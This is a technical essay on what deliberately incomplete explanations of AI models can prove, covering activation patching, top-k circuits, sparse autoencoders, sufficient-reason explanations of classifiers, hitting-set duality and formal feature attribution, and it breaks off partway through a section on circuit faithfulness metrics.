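# What a deliberately incomplete explanation of a model licenses one to conclude

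## What a partial explanation is and what it can be asked to support

A partial explanation of an AI model is an account of the model's behaviour that deliberately leaves out some inputs, internal components, reasons or samples. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models arrive at their outputs, rarely produce any other kind. Large models contain billions of adjustable numbers, and an account that kept them all would be as hard to read as the model itself. So a list of rules covers only some inputs, a diagram of a model's internal wiring shows only the strongest connections, and a score for a word's importance comes from a sample of tests. Developers and auditors cite these accounts to support claims about what a model does and, sometimes, what it does not do. How well an account supports such a claim depends on the remainder, which is everything the account leaves out.

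A language model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers run the same model on "the capital of Italy is", record the numbers that one internal component produces, and paste them into the same component during the run on the French prompt. The output changes to "Rome". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to illustrate the technique, and notes that the swap shows which components matter for the difference between the two prompts but nothing about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

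A reader might draw any of these conclusions from it:

1. *On this prompt, changing this one component is enough to turn "Paris" into "Rome".* The run proves this. The network is a fixed mathematical function, and no later discovery about its other components could overturn the result.
2. *The same swap works for nearly all pairs of countries.* One run cannot establish that, but a sample can. Suppose researchers draw 300 pairs at random and the swap produces the expected capital every time. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would turn up less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). They can then state, with 95% confidence, that the swap fails on fewer than 1 pair in 100, for pairs drawn in the same way and prompts worded in the same way.
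3. *Nothing else in the model does this job.* Neither the run nor the sample supports this. Some other component might produce the same change, and nobody tried it. Another 300 pairs of countries would not help either, because they vary the prompt and leave the other components unexamined.

The licence of a conclusion is how strongly an explanation supports it. An explanation can prove a conclusion, make it probable with a stated error, or only suggest it. A partial explanation can at most suggest that no other part of the model does the same job. That claim may still be true, and may be a good hypothesis to test next.

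### Networks and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the numbers in the chain, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, and no engineer writes the resulting procedure. For each input, the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Researchers divide the network into components such as neurons, layers and attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text).

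A circuit is a subset of these components and their connections that researchers propose produces a behaviour. They often find one by scoring every connection and keeping the *k* highest. They test it by ablation, which replaces a component's activity with zero, an average, a worst-case value or, as in the capitals example, a value from another input. If they ablate everything outside the circuit and the outputs barely change, the circuit has high faithfulness.

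An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or an internal component contributed to an output. Some methods calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in the feature, and others delete features in many combinations and average the effects. According to Sharkey and colleagues, many of the methods that use tiny changes give only a first-order approximation of the ideal score, and sometimes a poor one.

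Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty, which is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a label for one neuron rarely fits. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries, called features or latents, often match something a person can name. But the rewriting loses information. When researchers put a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model's ability to predict text fell to that of a model with a tenth of its training compute. Sharkey and colleagues also report that a simple linear formula predicts much of the error from the original activations, so the error is not just noise. Some researchers collect the error in an "error node", which makes the total match the original activations but doesn't explain what the node contains.

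### What gets left out

The omissions fall into a few kinds, and the difference matters because the kinds do not allow the same repairs.

- **Inputs.** A rule list might account for 90% of the loan applications that a model refuses and leave the other refusals alone.
- **Components.** A circuit might keep 50 connections out of several thousand, and an analysis with a sparse autoencoder might discuss ten features out of millions.
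- **Alternative reasons.** An account can give one set of facts that was enough for the output and pass over another set that was also enough.
- **Samples.** An exact attribution that tests every combination of 30 features needs more than a billion tests (2³⁰). Software runs a few thousand and reports an estimate.

A random sample allows us to estimate the error in generalizing to unseen cases, because probability theory can quantify how closely they resemble the sampled ones. Keeping only a network's top-ranked components doesn't allow such an estimate, because the omitted components were chosen for their low scores and so differ from the kept ones by design. A low score shows only that a component looks unimportant by the measure used to rank it.

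In the classic example of an omitted reason, from *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (Hempel, 1965), someone heats and stretches a copper rod at the same time, and the rod gets longer. One explanation is that copper lengthens when heated, and another is that copper lengthens under stress. For Hempel, whether either explanation is defective because it ignores the other cause depends on exactly what is to be explained. Either is enough to explain why the rod lengthened at all, but neither explains why it lengthened by a given number of millimetres.

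### Partial, false and beside the point

An explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) warn that a plausible explanation of a network may be incomplete or, worse, a confabulation that corresponds to nothing inside the model. They cite two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and gave seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but with contradictory mechanisms. Omission alone cannot produce such a contradiction. The statements in a true account remain true when others are removed, and true statements do not contradict one another, so at least one of the two explanations contains an error.

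This holds only for deleting whole statements. Deleting a qualifier from inside a statement can make a true statement false, which is easy to do when shortening an account. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators looked at the texts that most strongly activated a given direction in the model's activations and wrote down what the direction seemed to mean. When the texts came from a different dataset, the annotators gave the same direction a dramatically different meaning. Each label was plausibly a fair summary for its own dataset but became false without the words "in this dataset".

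Other evidence fails because it is of the wrong kind. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept off a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use that information, and training more probes would not show whether it does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives two further conditions for activations to represent a property. Removing the information must damage the model's performance, and inserting it where it does not belong must make the model mistake its input in the predicted way. Both tests are interventions, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl places one rung above correlation on his "ladder of causation."

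A rough test for telling a partial explanation from the other two is whether more of the same material would complete it. Adding rules extends a rule list, and adding connections extends a circuit. But more probes can't substitute for an intervention, and more detail can't correct an explanation that describes a mechanism the model doesn't have.

### The complete record is available

An explanation of a neural network can leave nothing out, in a sense that has no parallel in biology or physics, but this completeness does not provide understanding. Anyone who has the weights can print every multiplication and addition between a prompt and its output, repeat the run exactly, and change any number along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this position to that of a physicist who has perfect knowledge of every particle and can move each atom at will.

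One well-studied case is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers could inspect its weights throughout, but they worked out only later that it was using a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. They did this by finding a pattern that let them explain the network without referring to most of its individual weights.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression for this reason, though not every compression helps; readers learn little from a zip file, for example. They also endorse the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people only ever interpret a network at a given scale of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Explanations therefore normally leave things out, and incompleteness alone is not an objection to an account.

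### The dispute over completeness

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought that two popular ideals of complete explanation made no sense. One is to explain every aspect of an event. The eruption of Vesuvius in the year 79 has infinitely many aspects, including which museum now displays a particular victim's remains, so nobody could even describe it completely. The other, which he called explanatory closure, is to explain every fact that the explanation relies on, which leads to an infinite regress. He required only that the premises of a complete explanation imply the sentence to be explained or, for a statistical explanation, give that sentence the stated probability.

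Explanations can miss even that standard, some more seriously than others. "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" leaves out a law that every listener can supply, and Hempel regarded such gaps as harmless. He objected more to Freud's explanation of a slip of the pen. Freud had written "October 20th" in his notes in September, and he attributed the slip to a wish that a patient due on that date were already there. Even if it is a law that slips of the pen express wishes, it follows only that Freud would make *some* slip expressing the wish, not that he would make this one. Hempel used the term "partial explanation" more narrowly than this report does, only for accounts like Freud's that establish something weaker than what they are meant to explain. The same problem arises when an experimenter finds a component that pushes a model's output towards Italian subjects and presents this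 as the reason why the model wrote "Rome".

An explanation sketch, Hempel's term for an outline that might grow into an explanation, is looser still. *Explanation Sketches* (1965), a discussion note on his view of historians, quotes his condition that filling out the sketch "requires further empirical research". Unlike the missing law about butter, the missing part of a sketch does not come from common knowledge.

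*Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton, 1981) treats explanation as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. It describes an ideal explanatory text containing every link in the causal history of an event, with the laws and mechanisms behind each link, at every level of description. Nobody will ever write such a text, and it might be infinitely long. A real explanation is explanatory to the extent that it helps a reader correctly answer questions about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" conveys a little of it, and a physics textbook conveys much more. On this view, a shortened explanation still explains, but to a lesser degree. Neural networks are an unusual case because the lowest level of the text, the arithmetic of a single run, is finite and already written, while the higher levels are missing.

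The more recent dispute concerns mechanisms. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, observed that some models only sketch an explanation, leaving out crucial details or covering them with filler terms. His example was the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, which gave a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, critics took him to hold that more relevant detail always makes a better explanation, and they answered that dropping detail sometimes improves one. Craver denies holding that view. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, restate the position that Craver and David Kaplan defend. On this view, a model must reveal some details of the underlying mechanism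 to explain how something works, but it need not give all of them, and it is not better simply for giving more.

The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, proposes a procedure for deciding which details an explanation can leave out. One starts with everything that influenced the event, then removes or weakens premises for as long as the rest still entail that the event occurred. An explanation of why a window shattered can leave out the exact path of each shard, because the window would have shattered whatever paths the shards took.

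*Should Explanations Omit the Details?* defends nearly the opposite view, that adding information always improves an explanation, and accounts for the apparent exceptions. In one example, Bob coughs during a concert and the conductor is annoyed. Most people would leave Bob out of the explanation, since anyone's cough would have annoyed the conductor. But "if someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" is logically stronger than "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", because it covers everybody in the hall. Dropping detail from the "if" part of a generalisation therefore adds information, but the statement of what actually happened should still include the fact that it was Bob who coughed.

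### Easier to understand, weaker as evidence

The coughing example also shows the drawback of generalizing. A claim about everybody in the hall can be false in many more ways than a claim about Bob, and the only evidence is one cough. The capitals experiment has the same problem. "Give this component Italy's values and the model outputs Rome" is shorter and more useful than the same sentence with the exact prompt attached, and it probably helps a reader understand more. But the experiment only suggests that the shorter sentence is true, while it proved the longer one.

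An omission can therefore make an explanation easier to understand but weaker as evidence. Railton similarly warned against treating every virtue of an explanation as an explanatory virtue, since being easier to confirm or apply does not make it a better explanation. A person can keep a circuit of twenty connections in mind, but an auditor who needs to know whether anything else in the model produces the behaviour would learn more from an unreadable table of every connection's measured effect. Strevens's procedure avoids this weakness for the one outcome it explains, because it checks after each removal that the outcome still follows. A list that stops at twenty connections for convenience has not been checked in this way.

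Which conclusions survive truncation, then? Let *N* be everything that could matter (all the components, say, or all the inputs), *S* the part that the explanation covers, and *R* the remainder. If some member of *S* has a property, then some member of *N* has it, whatever *R* contains. "There is a part that does X" is safe for this reason. If every member of *S* has the property, it follows that every member of *N* has it only on the further premise that every member of *R* does too. "Only this part does X" and "nothing else does X" likewise need the premise that no member of *R* does X. The general form of these added premises is the closure assumption: nothing relevant lies in the remainder. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with Hempel's explanatory closure.)

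The claim that a part does X is safe only if "does X" describes what the part does while the rest of the network is running. Suppose a component raises the score for "Rome" by 2 points and another component, outside the circuit, lowers it by 3. It is still true that a component pushes towards "Rome", but the model may not output "Rome". A researcher who measured the first component with everything else ablated has shown what it does in the ablated network, and needs another argument to show that it does the same in the full one.

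The closure assumption needs its own support. Checking every member of *R* proves it, checking a random sample gives it an error rate, and without any checking it is a guess. A conclusion that depends on the assumption can be no better supported than the assumption is, so a rigorous proof about *S* combined with an unexamined assumption about *R* yields only a suggestion about *N*. Database designers make this assumption explicitly and call it the closed-world assumption. For example, if a flight is not in the timetable, the system treats it as not existing. That is reasonable for an airline, which decides what flies and writes the timetable. Interpretability researchers did not put the mechanisms into the model, so inferring that a mechanism is absent because nobody has listed it is an argument from ignorance unless the search would probably have found it.

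### Three meanings of "complete"

Writers on interpretability use "completeness" for at least three different properties, and a reader who confuses them can mistake a statement about arithmetic for a closure assumption that somebody has checked. We can distinguish them with Hempel's copper rod, treated as a function of two inputs, heat and stress, that returns 1 if the rod lengthens and 0 if it does not. Either input alone is enough to lengthen the rod, and in this case both are present.

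*Attributions that sum to the output.* An attribution method is complete in this sense if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at some baseline:

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x₀)

Integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks, and Shapley values both give scores that add up to the full difference between a model's output and its output at a baseline. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a rod lengthens by one unit when it is heated, stressed or both. With the cold, unstressed rod as the baseline, the Shapley values for a rod that is both heated and stressed are ½ for heat and ½ for stress. The values are the same for a material that lengthens by one unit only when heat and stress act together. The scores add up to the full change in both cases, but they don't show whether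 either cause is enough or both are needed.

Suppose a network computes the rod's behaviour with one component that handles heat and another that handles stress. A circuit that contains only the heat component still returns 1 after researchers ablate the stress component, so it is perfectly faithful on this input. However, it lacks circuit completeness because it omits a component that contributes to the behaviour.

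*Exhaustive lists.* A list of sufficient conditions is complete, and is called a cover, if every input that gives the output meets at least one of them. For the rod, the complete list is "heated" and "stressed". Knowing that a rod meets either condition is enough to conclude that it will lengthen. A reader given only "heated" cannot tell what a cold rod under stress will do. If the reader has both conditions and knows there are no others, they can also conclude that a cold, unstressed rod will not lengthen.

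None of these properties guarantees the others. An auditor who hears that an attribution is "complete" knows that the scores add up, but not whether removing the highest-scoring feature would change the output. Removing it would change the output for the imaginary material but not for the copper rod.

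## Covers cut short: what a partial list of reasons proves

When a classifier is simple enough to write as a logical formula, it is possible to state exactly what a shortened list of reasons proves. Take a classifier that reads three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. It returns yes when A and B both hold, and also when C holds without A. In symbols it computes (A∧B) ∨ (¬A∧C), where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". There are eight possible inputs:

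| A | B | C | Output | Shortest conditions that guarantee a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | ¬A∧C |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | ¬A∧C, B∧C |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | A∧B |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | A∧B, B∧C |

A condition is an implicant of an output if every input that meets the condition gets that output. A∧B∧C is an implicant of yes, but C is superfluous because A∧B already guarantees a yes. An implicant is prime if dropping any part of it breaks the guarantee. The classifier has three prime implicants for yes: A∧B, ¬A∧C and B∧C. B∧C is easy to miss because the formula does not contain it. But when B and C both hold, A∧B guarantees a yes if A is true, and ¬A∧C guarantees a yes if A is false.

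A∧B and ¬A∧C already form a cover, or complete list, since each of the four positive inputs meets one of them.

### A cover that stops early

An explanation that lists only A∧B proves a yes for two of the four positive inputs, but doesn't determine the answer for the other six of the eight inputs. Reading "yes if A and B" as "yes only if A and B" requires the closure assumption, which is that the list covers every yes. That assumption is false here because two inputs without A also get a yes.

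With yes-or-no features, a rule with *k* conditions covers 1/2ᵏ of all possible inputs, so a rule with ten conditions covers about one in a thousand. An auditor can use this to calculate how much of the input space a short list of rules leaves uncovered, after allowing for overlaps. This share may differ from how often the uncovered inputs occur in practice.

Adding a partial cover for the negative output leaves fewer inputs undetermined. Suppose the explanation also states that A∧¬B guarantees a no. The two rules together then settle all four inputs where A is true and none of the four where A is false. The right answer for the four inputs where A is false is "undetermined", and a reader who knows the two rules can identify all four.

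Engineers who design digital circuits also leave the output unspecified for some inputs, which they call "don't cares". A program called Espresso assigns these inputs whatever outputs make the formula short. That suits a designer who would accept either output, but a trained classifier already has an output for every input. The simplest formula that agrees with both rules above is "B", and it gives the wrong output for two of the four undetermined inputs.

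Extending a formula to unseen inputs can still be justified statistically if the known inputs are a random sample. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, apply Espresso to randomly drawn rows of a truth table and build a small neural network from the resulting formula. The formula describes their network exactly, but it may disagree with the original function on unseen rows. Their bound on how often it does so shrinks with the square root of the number of rows observed. The bound requires, among other conditions, that each stage of the procedure has to correct for only a few features.

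### Reasons missing from a complete cover

A sufficient reason explains one decision. It is a set of the input's feature values that fixes the output whatever values the other features take, and removing any value from the set would break that guarantee. Equivalently, it is a prime implicant that the input satisfies. At A=B=C=1 there are two, {A,B} and {B,C}. A sufficient reason is also called an "abductive explanation" or "PI-explanation", as *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes. The guarantee covers only the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) observes that the standard definition does not preserve the model's confidence, so changing the other features could lower it from 99% to 51% without violating the guarantee.

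The cover {A∧B, ¬A∧C} gives the correct output for every input, but it contains only one of the two reasons for the decision at A=B=C=1. A reader who mistakes the cover for a complete list of reasons would conclude that this decision depends on A, although B and C guarantee a yes without it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses the same function with different letters to show that an algorithm based on covers can miss reasons.

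A full cover determines every output, so the missing reason can be recovered from it. The consensus rule takes two conditions that disagree about one feature, drops that feature, and joins the remaining parts with "and". From A∧B and ¬A∧C, it yields B∧C. Repeating this until nothing new appears, and discarding conditions with superfluous parts, produces every prime implicant. The truncated cover {A∧B} has only one condition, so the rule has nothing to combine and the missing reasons cannot be recovered.

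Darwiche and Hirth built a fast procedure on this idea. Given a classifier in the form of a suitable logical circuit, such as a flow chart that tests the features in a fixed order, it computes the "complete reason" for a decision, which is all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, even when the number of reasons is exponential. Getting the circuit can be harder, since compiling a classifier into this form may produce an enormous circuit.

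### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Now let A be a protected attribute, such as sex. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and they call a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They prove two results about how these definitions relate to reasons:

- A decision is biased exactly when *every* one of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature.
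- A classifier is biased exactly when *some* decision has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature.

An auditor who has found only the reason {A,B} for the decision at A=B=C=1 can already prove that the classifier is biased, but cannot yet tell whether that decision is biased. A is not superfluous in {A,B}, so there must be an input where B holds and changing A changes the output. This happens when B holds and C does not, where the output is yes with A and no without it. Finding {B,C} would then show that the decision at A=B=C=1 is not biased, because this reason does not contain A.

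With several protected attributes, testing them one at a time can miss a biased decision. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college that admits applicants with good grades if they also meet at least one of three conditions, which are passing the entrance exam, being male and coming from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob is a man from a rich hometown who has good grades but failed the exam. Changing his sex or his hometown alone leaves him admitted, but changing both gets him rejected. His two sufficient reasons, {good grades, male} and {good grades, rich hometown}, each contain a protected feature, although they have none in common. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission is unbiased because her grades and exam result are enough, but {good grades, rich hometown} is also a sufficient reason for it, which proves that the classifier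 is biased.

### Relevant, necessary and irrelevant features

Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant to a decision if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason, necessary if it occurs in all of them, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. Suppose a search at A=B=C=1 stops after finding {A,B}. C then looks irrelevant and A looks necessary, but neither is true. The search does prove that A and B are relevant, because a feature has to occur in only one sufficient reason to be relevant.

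Contrastive reasons offer a way to support claims about every reason without the full list. A contrastive reason is a set of features, none of them superfluous, whose change can alter the output. At A=B=C=1, changing B alone turns the yes into a no, so {B} is a contrastive reason. Changing only A or only C does nothing, but changing both gives a no, so {A,C} is the other contrastive reason.

Every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason. If a pair shared none, one could fix the features in the sufficient reason, which guarantees a yes, and still get a no by changing those in the contrastive reason. Since {B} is a contrastive reason with only one member, B must be in every sufficient reason, including any not yet found.

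The full relationship is called hitting-set duality. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, and it is minimal if every member is needed. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) traces the idea to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty devices.

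Huang and colleagues decide whether a feature is necessary by holding every other feature fixed and checking whether changing that one can alter the output. For a yes-or-no feature, this takes one run of the model. Relevance can be much harder to decide. To show that a feature is irrelevant, one has to rule it out of every reason. For monotonic classifiers, where raising an input never lowers the output, necessity can be decided in polynomial time, but relevance is NP-hard, so no known method decides it quickly in every case as the number of features grows.

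The contrastive reason {A,C} also shows that findings about single features cannot always be combined. At A=B=C=1, changing A alone makes no difference, and neither does changing C alone, but changing both does. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states the general result for neural networks, which means that software cannot test pixels separately and then safely discard all those that made no difference on their own.

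### A search that can stop at any time

Enumeration algorithms use the duality to find reasons one by one. At A=B=C=1, a run could go like this:

1. Hold all three features fixed and release them one at a time for as long as the output stays guaranteed. Releasing C is safe, but then neither A nor B can go. This gives the sufficient reason {A,B}.
2. Pick a hitting set of the reasons found so far, such as {A}, and ask whether changing it can alter the output. It cannot, so the remaining features, B and C, must be sufficient. Neither is superfluous, which gives {B,C}.
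3. The hitting sets of {A,B} and {B,C} with nothing superfluous are {B} and {A,C}. Changing either can alter the output, so both are contrastive reasons.
4. No untried hitting set is left. By the duality, both lists are complete.

Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm because it has a usable result whenever someone stops it. Each reason it has found by then is proved. If it runs to the end, it also proves that there are no others, so the closure assumption becomes a theorem. Stopping one step early can leave this unproved even if the list is already complete, as it is here after step 2.

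### Formal feature attribution from a partial list

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, measure a feature's importance to a decision by its formal feature attribution, the proportion of the decision's sufficient reasons that contain the feature. At A=B=C=1, B scores 1 while A and C score ½ each. A search that stops after finding {A,B} would estimate 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the absolute errors would sum to 1.

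The same pattern occurs in one of their examples, a model that predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000. For one man, education and working hours together are a sufficient reason, and so are education and marital status. Education appears in both reasons, so it scores 1, while the other two features score ½. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score features by testing random variations of an input, gave weight to a fourth feature, relationship, which is in neither reason.

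To measure how fast the estimates improve, Yu and colleagues shrank images to 100 pixels so they could find every reason and compute the exact scores. They tested 15 images from each dataset on boosted trees, models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The table gives the average total error over the 100 pixels.

| Task | LIME | SHAP | Partial list, 10 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
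|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 3 | 11.50 | 10.07 | 5.74 | 4.62 | 2.67 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 12.64 | 8.28 | 4.16 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| Pneumonia or normal X-ray | 17.32 | 17.90 | 5.37 | 3.39 | 1.64 |

These figures count as errors only if one accepts formal feature attribution as the right measure of importance. Neither LIME nor SHAP is designed to estimate that quantity (SHAP approximates Shapley values), so the figures do not show that either method performs its intended task badly.

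For full-size images of 784 pixels, the exact scores could not be computed, so the estimates were compared with those from the partial list after two hours. The one-hour estimates differed from the two-hour ones by between 2.2 and 3.1 in total. This shows that the estimates were settling, but possibly on the wrong values. It is still not known whether they generally approach the exact scores quickly. The search order determines which reasons turn up first, so a partial list is not a random sample of the full one and the usual margins of error do not apply.

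Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, prove that computing the scores is #P-hard even when all the contrastive reasons are known and each contains only two features. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. They also compared search strategies on 75 images and short texts. Searching for sufficient reasons directly took 54 minutes on average to finish, while searching for contrastive reasons, which also turns up sufficient ones, took more than five hours. Early on, the slower search gave better estimates from fewer reasons because the reasons it found were more varied. Switching from the slower search to the faster one partway gave good early estimates and finished in 58 minutes. The number of reasons on a partial list therefore does not reliably indicate how accurate its scores are.

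*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) extends the method to finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, and describes the resulting scores as an unbiased measure of influence. That description can apply only to scores from the full list of reasons.

### When some inputs cannot occur

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that in practice at least one of A and C always holds. This removes two inputs from the table, and every remaining input with B gets a yes. {B} is then a sufficient reason by itself, and A and C are irrelevant to the decision at A=B=C=1.

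{A,B} still guarantees a yes, but part of it is now superfluous. In general, ruling out inputs cannot break a guarantee, but it can invalidate a proof that a feature is relevant. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that every sufficient reason contains a reason that holds under the constraints, and that entirely new reasons can also appear.

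Some of the new reasons are misleading. Suppose only women can be pregnant, and a classifier looks only at sex and returns yes for women. Every possible pregnant applicant gets a yes, so {pregnant} is a sufficient reason even though the classifier never uses that feature. If only sex is protected, this reason contains no protected feature, so an auditor who applied Darwiche and Hirth's test to it would find the decision unbiased. Their theorems don't cover this case because they assume that every combination of features is possible.

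The number of such reasons can grow quickly. In another of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier copies a single feature, which is 1 exactly when at least half of the other features are 1. If there are 20 others, all equal to 1, then any ten of them are a sufficient reason, which makes 184,756 reasons besides the copied feature itself. To avoid this, Cooper and Amgoud keep a reason only if no other reason covers all the same possible inputs and more. This removes {pregnant}, because {woman} covers every pregnant applicant and other women too.

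Checking only a sample of inputs reduces the extra computation needed to find reasons under constraints. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts such sample-based reasons because exact checks are unlikely to scale to large models. Sample-based reasons are certain to match exact ones only if the sample contains every possible input. Cooper and Amgoud warn that they can also contradict each other, which exact reasons never do. Suppose the sample contains only an input with A, B and C, which gets a yes, and an input with A alone, which gets a no. Within the sample, C is enough for a yes and the absence of B is enough for a no. An input with A and C but not B meets both conditions, so the reasons imply both a yes and a no.

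Another approach accepts a stated chance of error. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) looks for smaller sets that give the same output with a probability above some threshold. If all eight inputs are equally likely, B alone gives a yes with probability ¾. That figure depends on both the classifier and the assumed distribution of inputs. Computing the smallest such sets is prohibitively hard for classifiers in general, but Izza and colleagues found close approximations efficiently for decision trees and several other simple models.

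### Text, graphs and neural networks

With a fixed list of features, every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the whole input determines the output, but a decision may have none when inputs vary in size. For example, if a reason is a stretch of text, "great" cannot be a sufficient reason for a positive label, because "not great" contains it and is negative. A review that consists only of "great" therefore has no sufficient reason for its positive label. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) prove that every input has a sufficient reason exactly when no input is part of another with a different label.

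Nine of the ten molecule, protein and text datasets checked contain pairs in which one example is part of another with a different label, so no classifier that fits those labels can have a sufficient reason for every decision. In MUTAG, a dataset of molecules that do or do not cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are part of another molecule with a different label. A weaker requirement is only that the output stay the same when everything outside the explanation is deleted. Some explanation always meets this requirement, but on some tasks that explanation carries no information about the classifier.

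For neural networks, the main obstacle is computing time. Most methods start with all the pixels fixed and release as many as they can while a verifier proves that the output stays the same. FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, speeds this up by replacing exact verification with quick upper and lower limits on the network's outputs, computed for many pixels at once. On a network that classifies traffic signs, FAME kept 322 features on average and took 7 seconds, while the previous best method, VERIX+, kept 338 and took 185 seconds. FAME was also faster on the other three networks, and kept fewer features on two of them but slightly more on the third.

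These guarantees are narrower than the ones for A, B and C. They hold only while each released pixel stays within 0.05 of its original value for handwritten digits, or 0.01 for traffic signs, in the network's input units. They don't show that the network would give the same answer if someone blanked those pixels out.

The quick limits also weaken what the explanation proves about the features it includes. FAME's fast results are sufficient but may contain superfluous pixels, so a pixel's presence does not prove that it is relevant. On one digit network, the fast version kept 122 pixels on average, and a slower exact pass reduced this to 114. Similarly, the method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a simplified version of the network, and its explanations shrink as it restores detail. Someone who stops it early has a set that provably fixes the output, but cannot yet conclude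 that any particular feature in the set matters.

Other recent methods prove reasons about a simpler part of the problem. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) searches for prime implicants among concepts in deep vision models. Its proofs concern a linear classifier that turns concept scores into a prediction, so they don't show whether the scores track those concepts. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) study a linear model that classifies documents using their own words and those of linked documents. They can quickly compute a reason for each prediction that provably holds whichever of the other words are deleted, though the proof doesn't cover adding new words. They then train decision trees on these reasons to get general rules for the whole model. Because the trees generalise from examples, the proofs do not extend to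 the rules, so Cavalcante and Rocha measure how often the rules agree with the model.

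## Top-k circuits: sufficient, necessary and omitted parts

Each rule in a partial cover comes with its own proof, and a reader can work out which inputs the rules leave undetermined. By contrast, a successful test of a top-*k* circuit in a language model shows only that the kept connections are sufficient under that test's conditions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that people often call the kept part *the* mechanism, which implies that the behaviour depends on it and that no other circuit could produce it.

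### Building a top-k circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, which are blocks of neurons that process each position in the text separately. Each component can pass its output to every later one, which makes about 32,000 connections. A typical procedure for cutting them down has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a way to measure it. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
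2. Score each connection by how much the measure changes when that connection alone is missing.
3. Rank the connections and keep the top *k*.
4. Ablate all the others at once and run the model on test prompts.
5. Compare the result with the full model's. If it falls too far short, increase *k* and try again.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes how to score a connection exactly by overwriting its value, rerunning the model and comparing the outputs. That takes a run for every connection, so many programs instead estimate all the scores together from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each value.

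These estimates can be wrong about which connections a behaviour needs. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to prune connections from GPT-2 small in batches, checking the result after each cut. Between 30% and 50% of the connections in its final circuits had estimated scores too low to be included in a top-*k* circuit of the same size. Deleting those connections made the circuits less faithful for nine of the ten behaviours.

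To put faithfulness on a common scale, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, use this formula:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

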